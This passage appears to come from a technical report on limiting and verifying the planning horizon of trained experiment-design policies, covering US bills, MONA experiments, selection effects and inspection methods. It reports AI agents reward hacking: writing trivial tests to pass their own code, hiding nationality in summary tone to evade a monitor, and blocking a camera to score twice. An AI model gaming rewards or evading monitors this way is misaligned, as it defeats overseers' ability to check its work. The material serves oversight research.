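More recent American proposals rely mainly on capabilities and behaviour. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), its definition covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Here "plan" describes an ability, so a stored strategy could count as much as one found by search.

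Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. This wording matters for frozen policies because their developers can add a planner later. Guo and colleagues built COPEx partly from an ALINE policy in this way, though neither system is anywhere near the bill's standard.

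The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the bill, quotes one of them, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Whether a system has this trait depends more on the subject of its experiments than on its planning horizon. A greedy selector might have it if it chose machine-learning experiments well enough, while a far-sighted policy for locating chemical leaks wouldn't.

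Representative Brad Sherman proposed a different approach in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) would extend a definition in a House bill to AI processes that may show signs of certain properties, including deception, shutdown avoidance and "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy". The list doesn't explicitly mention acquiring resources or access, so the laboratory's request for a better instrument would not clearly fall under it.

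Another bill, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, lists the ability to operate autonomously for long periods among the features of the systems the programme would have to assess. How long a system can run without people is separate from how far ahead it plans, since a greedy selector could run an automated laboratory for a year and a policy that plans far ahead could finish its campaign in a minute.

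The bill would also require developers to provide their code, training data, model weights and training details on request. An inspector could use the code and training details to look for a long training horizon in a system that does no search. But the bill applies only to advanced systems, with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ according to Legisletter, so it wouldn't cover a network as small as DAD's.

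## Limiting the training horizon and verifying the limit

A rule meant to limit a trained policy's foresight has to apply to its training. In the strictest version, each design gets credit only for its own experiment, so the training horizon is zero. Existing methods need only small changes to comply, but far-sighted behaviour can return even when the reward formula stays the same.

### A capped training recipe

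The reward for a design is the expected information gain (EIG) of its own experiment, given the history so far. Kriz and colleagues calculate it for their K = 1 policy by summing over a fixed list of candidates and every possible answer. They also tried rewarding the information gained from the answer that occurred, which is a noisier signal. The model solved 43.3% of animal games when trained on the expected gain and 34.0% when trained on the actual gain, but training on the actual gain worked better for celebrity games.

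This reward doesn't make training greedy by itself. One-step gains add up to the total EIG, so a program that sums them and differentiates through the whole campaign, as DAD does, still trains a far-sighted policy. The developer also has to cut the connections between steps:

1. Reward each design with the EIG of its own experiment, and add no bonus for what it makes possible later.
2. Use no critic, because its estimates bring later rewards into a one-step target.
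3. When calculating gradients, treat earlier designs and outcomes as constants, both in the network's input and in the reward.
4. If the policy samples its designs, multiply each design's log-probability by its own reward alone.
5. Where possible, train on histories that the policy didn't produce, such as campaigns with random designs.
6. Record all these choices, and keep the code, the starting weights and every training run, including the failures.

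The third step requires detaching earlier designs in both the network's input and the reward, and it is easy to miss the reward. In the line-cutting example, detaching the first cut only in the input still produces the far-sighted cuts, because the second cut's reward depends on where the first one fell. Detaching it in the reward too moves the first cut to the greedy position of 1/2. JADAI, from Bracher and colleagues, detaches earlier designs only in the input.

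Kriz and colleagues' Twenty Questions training follows the fifth step. It starts from 1,200 unfinished games that GPT-5 played, so with K = 1 the policy's questions never affect a later training example. The drawback is that the policy isn't trained on the histories its own questions lead to.

A looser cap could allow credit for a fixed number of later experiments. *MONA* describes such a scheme and notes that rewards beyond the limit still affect an early action's credit indirectly, by influencing how the agent learns to act at later steps. A horizon of zero avoids this indirect effect.

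### Experiments with a shorter horizon

The closest experimental evidence that a shorter training horizon prevents unwanted behaviour also comes from *MONA*, published in January 2025 by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper studies multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, but its agents don't choose experiments.

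MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training optimises one action at a time, but the reward can include an overseer's judgement, made without seeing what the action leads to, of how useful it will be later. An agent can therefore learn a long-range plan, but only if the overseer expects each step to help.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the tests also earn credit for the code's later score, and the model learned to make them trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA, the tests earned no credit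 for the code's score. The model's code passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set of good ones. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then makes a decision from the summary alone, while a monitor penalises any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. The reward is +1 for that decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that relies on income and expenses averages 0.4. The agent given ordinary training scored higher because it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not detect. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on its performance.

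The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from one step to the full episode of 50, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were still safe. They also trained neural networks on this task. According to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the final hacking rates in their released data were 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA.

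These results are good evidence that the horizon matters, because in the two language-model tasks both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they assigned credit for them. But those tasks have only two steps, and the longer task is a toy. MONA also does not address hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method offers no guarantee against multi-step hacks.

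The source of the approval also matters. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the outcome served as the approval for the summary. Hacking came back because the agent learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone. A developer of design policies might do something similar by simulating the rest of a campaign to score a preparatory experiment, which would bring back the long horizon through the score.

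Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple trained classifiers. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, and an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath suggests testing the method on automated experiments, where a system might learn to stop collecting data as soon as the results look significant.

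### How far-sighted behaviour can return

The capped recipe controls what training rewards, but a policy's behaviour also depends on the model that training started from. A language model may already have learned to prepare for later questions, and one-step training removes this habit only if the training includes situations where the habit lowers reward.

*MONA* reports mixed evidence on whether training can change a policy's existing behavior. When Farquhar and colleagues started from a Camera Dropbox policy that always hacked, MONA training removed the hack about as quickly as it taught the task from scratch. In the loan task, however, they once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject and so rarely received the reward. Unlike a language model,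 a small design network can avoid this problem by starting from random weights.

A developer could also train a network to imitate DAD's choices one at a time, with no reward from later experiments. The network's nominal training horizon would be zero, but a perfect copy would be as far-sighted as DAD. An approval bonus for future value can have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the bonus equals the exact value of acting optimally from then on, one-step training produces the best policy for the whole task.

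Foresight can also return when a developer chooses between finished policies. In the invented laboratory from the previous section, an ordinary test yields 1 bit, while a request for better instruments yields nothing at first but raises the next test's yield to 3 bits. A policy that makes the request first with probability p yields an average of 1 − p bits in its first step and 2 + p bits over a two-step campaign. The table shows four invented checkpoints from one capped training run.

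| Updates so far | Chance of requesting access | First step (bits) | Whole campaign (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.99 | 2.01 |

Every update follows the recipe, and the policy requests access less and less often as training proceeds. But a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best campaign total will choose the first checkpoint, which requests access 40 times as often as the last. Choosing a learning rate or random seed by campaign total has the same effect.

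Repeated selection can be much stronger. In population-based training, a program trains many networks at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Suppose one of 100 policies always makes the request and the others never do. If the program copies each of the best 20 once per round, and training between rounds doesn't remove this behavior, all 100 policies will make the request after nine rounds.

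*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports this effect in a game where an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Agents trained only on the current round's reward almost always refused to cooperate, as intended. When population-based training selected among them, they often cooperated, especially in large populations. Selection used only one round's reward, but that reward depended on the agent's previous move.

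In the same game, Q-learning sometimes failed without any selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time, even though it gave later rewards no weight. It couldn't see its previous move and usually repeated it, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. A design policy that sees its whole history is less vulnerable to this, but it could still happen if an experiment changed something the history leaves out, such as who has access to an instrument.

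To avoid selecting for foresight, a developer can compare candidates by their one-step EIG on a fixed set of histories that none of them produced. The average EIG per experiment in a policy's own campaigns would still reward foresight, because it is the total EIG divided by the number of experiments. In the laboratory, for example, a policy that always requests access averages 1.5 bits per step, compared with 1 bit for a policy that never does.

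Krueger and colleagues tried another remedy, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another agent receives the delayed benefit. It worked well in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

Selection can only favour behaviour that some candidate already shows. If untrained policies chose among 25 tests at random, about one in 25 would open with a particular preparatory test, but only one in 625 would open with a particular sequence of two. Choosing among a few checkpoints is therefore much less likely to produce foresight than training with a long horizon, unless the starting model already tends to run preparatory tests.

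### Greedy choices with lasting effects

A fully greedy policy can still change what happens later. If the laboratory's request also returned a calibration report worth 1.2 bits, a greedy policy would make the request to get the report, and would gain the access as well. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that an agent can stumble on the first step of a long hack because that step happens to be rewarded immediately. They consider this much less dangerous than optimising for the hack. A cap removes the incentive to prepare, but ruling out a particular action requires prohibiting it separately.

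The cap's effect also depends on what counts as one experiment. If a developer defines a batch of 30 measurements as a single design, one-step training will optimise all 30 together. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate. A rule for experiment selectors would similarly need to limit how much time, material or access a single experiment can use.

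### What a cap costs

The cost of a cap is the information that a campaign loses because of it:

cost = total EIG of the best uncapped policy − total EIG of the capped policy

In practice, a developer has to use the best uncapped policy that training can find, and may have only bounds on each policy's total. The smallest possible difference between the totals is the uncapped policy's lower bound minus the capped policy's upper bound, and the largest is the uncapped policy's upper bound minus the capped policy's lower bound.

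Both policies should come from the same training method. For the problem with two hidden sources, comparing DAD with the greedy loop would put the loss from a cap between 1.87 and 3.60 nats, but the loop's posterior errors probably inflate that figure. Estimating this loss also requires validating the training method first. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Shen and Huan, 2021) validated its method on a simple linear problem before comparing it with greedy design on a search for a contamination source.

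When the unknown has a finite list of possible values, an evaluator can bound the information lost to the cap without training a far-sighted policy. No policy can gain more than the initial entropy, H₀, so the loss can't exceed the average uncertainty that remains after a capped campaign. If the capped policy leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty on average, a far-sighted policy could gain at most 0.2 bits more.

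The loss from capping the planning horizon can rise and then fall as campaigns get longer. Suppose the laboratory starts with 6 bits of uncertainty and keeps its access to the better instruments after requesting it.

| Steps in campaign | Capped policy (bits) | Best policy (bits) | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
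| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The cap matters most in campaigns of intermediate length, because one step leaves no time to benefit from the request, and with six the ordinary tests identify the compound anyway. If experiments are expensive, the lost information also understates the cap's practical cost, because the capped policy needs six steps to learn what the best policy learns in three.

In some problems the cost is exactly zero. Suppose each reading equals an unknown number multiplied by a setting ξ, plus random noise. With normal distributions for the unknown and the noise, the total EIG is

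½ log( 1 + (s²/σ²)(ξ₁² + … + ξ_T²) )

where s is the prior standard deviation and σ is that of the noise. The best choice at every step is the largest setting available, whatever the other settings are, so greedy and far-sighted policies do the same thing.

Twenty Questions comes close to this. Kriz and colleagues' K = 2 policy showed a small advantage across three questions. Even if that advantage continued at the same rate for 20 questions, it would total about 0.23 nats, less than the K = 1 policy gains from one question on average. But the loss was large in their Cube-NM task. It can also be large when the system changes on its own between experiments, as in Huan and Marzouk's example of a plume that drifts with the wind.

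### Checking the training records

An inspector can't confirm a training horizon from the finished weights alone, so a rule would need to require records. Most of these records would cover the ways a policy could still come to plan beyond the limit.

| Record | What the inspector should confirm |
|---|---|
| Code for rewards and updates | Each design earns credit only for its own experiment |
| Critics, bonuses and teacher data | None of them supplies an estimate of later value or far-sighted choices to copy |
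| Starting weights | They are random or come from a model with its own training records |
| All runs and checkpoints | The developer didn't choose between them by campaign total |
| Simulator | One experiment is no larger than the rule allows |
| Digital fingerprint of the final weights | It matches the policy in use |

A description of the settings is no substitute for the code, as the mismatch between the two accounts of JADAI's window shows.

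The inspector can test the code directly by simulating a campaign and calculating how training would adjust the first design. She then multiplies all the later rewards by 100 and repeats the calculation with the same random numbers. If the cap works, the adjustment stays the same. Before the test, she should switch off any step that rescales rewards across a batch, because the rescaling would change the size of every adjustment.

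She can also rerun part of the training from one saved checkpoint and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. The two may not match exactly because, as Heath notes, common training software can give different results even with the same random seed.

### Training a one-step twin

Records can be incomplete or false, so the inspector also needs evidence from the policy's behaviour. One way to get it is to train a comparison policy with the same network, simulator and number of updates, but under the planning-horizon cap.

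Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, made this kind of comparison for models that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They trained ordinary models and twins in which errors on later tokens couldn't influence the computation at earlier ones. On an artificial task that required advance preparation, the twin's error was 1.03 and the ordinary model's was 0.003. On real text, the gap was slight for the small model GPT-2, with a loss of 3.40 for the twin and 3.28 for the ordinary model. A version that saw only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the twin could still use earlier computation, even though training had never rewarded that computation for helping later. Experiments with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters suggested that preparation matters more in larger models.

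For a design policy, the inspector should train several twins with different seeds. If the submitted policy has a lower one-step EIG than its twins on a fixed set of histories, but a higher total EIG over complete campaigns, it probably either had a longer training horizon than the developer reported or acquired foresight in one of the other ways.

How large a difference is suspicious depends on how much the twins vary. Foster and colleagues' 16 DAD networks had a standard deviation of about 0.06 nats. If capped twins varied as little, a submitted policy that gained 0.2 nats more than their average would stand out.

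If the submitted policy and the twins perform alike, the inspector should repeat the comparison on a task where preparation improves later results. The inspector should also consider the starting weights. If the policy and the twins all started from the weights of a far-sighted language model, they could all have inherited its tendency to plan ahead. For a small network, the inspector can check for this by training some twins from random weights.

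### Looking for look-ahead inside a network

Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside networks trained for games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They used a probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In positions where Leela found a single best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also found that the network's activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its output. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

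*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned by reinforcement, without a built-in model of the game, to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers found plans in the agent's internal activity, and altering them changed what it did. The agent also played better when it had extra time to compute, and its method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

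This complicates the claim that a trained policy does no planning when it acts. The policy runs no simulator, but it might still work through future steps inside the network. It is an open question how likely this is for a network as small as DAD's. A large language model like the one in AR-BED has far more capacity for it.

It isn't clear whether anyone has examined a design policy's internal activity in this way. An inspector could start by training a probe to predict, from the network's current activity, which design it will choose two experiments later. A successful prediction wouldn't be enough to show planning, because even a greedy policy's activity may reflect the likely location of a hidden source, which helps to predict later measurements. Wu and colleagues use "breadcrumbs" for features that are useful now and happen to be useful later as well. The inspector should therefore run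 the same probe on the one-step twins. If it works much better on the submitted policy, she can alter the activity that the probe reads and see whether the current design changes.

Neither result would be conclusive. A policy can follow a far-sighted strategy without looking ahead, if it learned the strategy as a set of fixed responses. A network can also look ahead but base its action on something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles where Leela's final choice is wrong and concludes that learned preferences can override its look-ahead.
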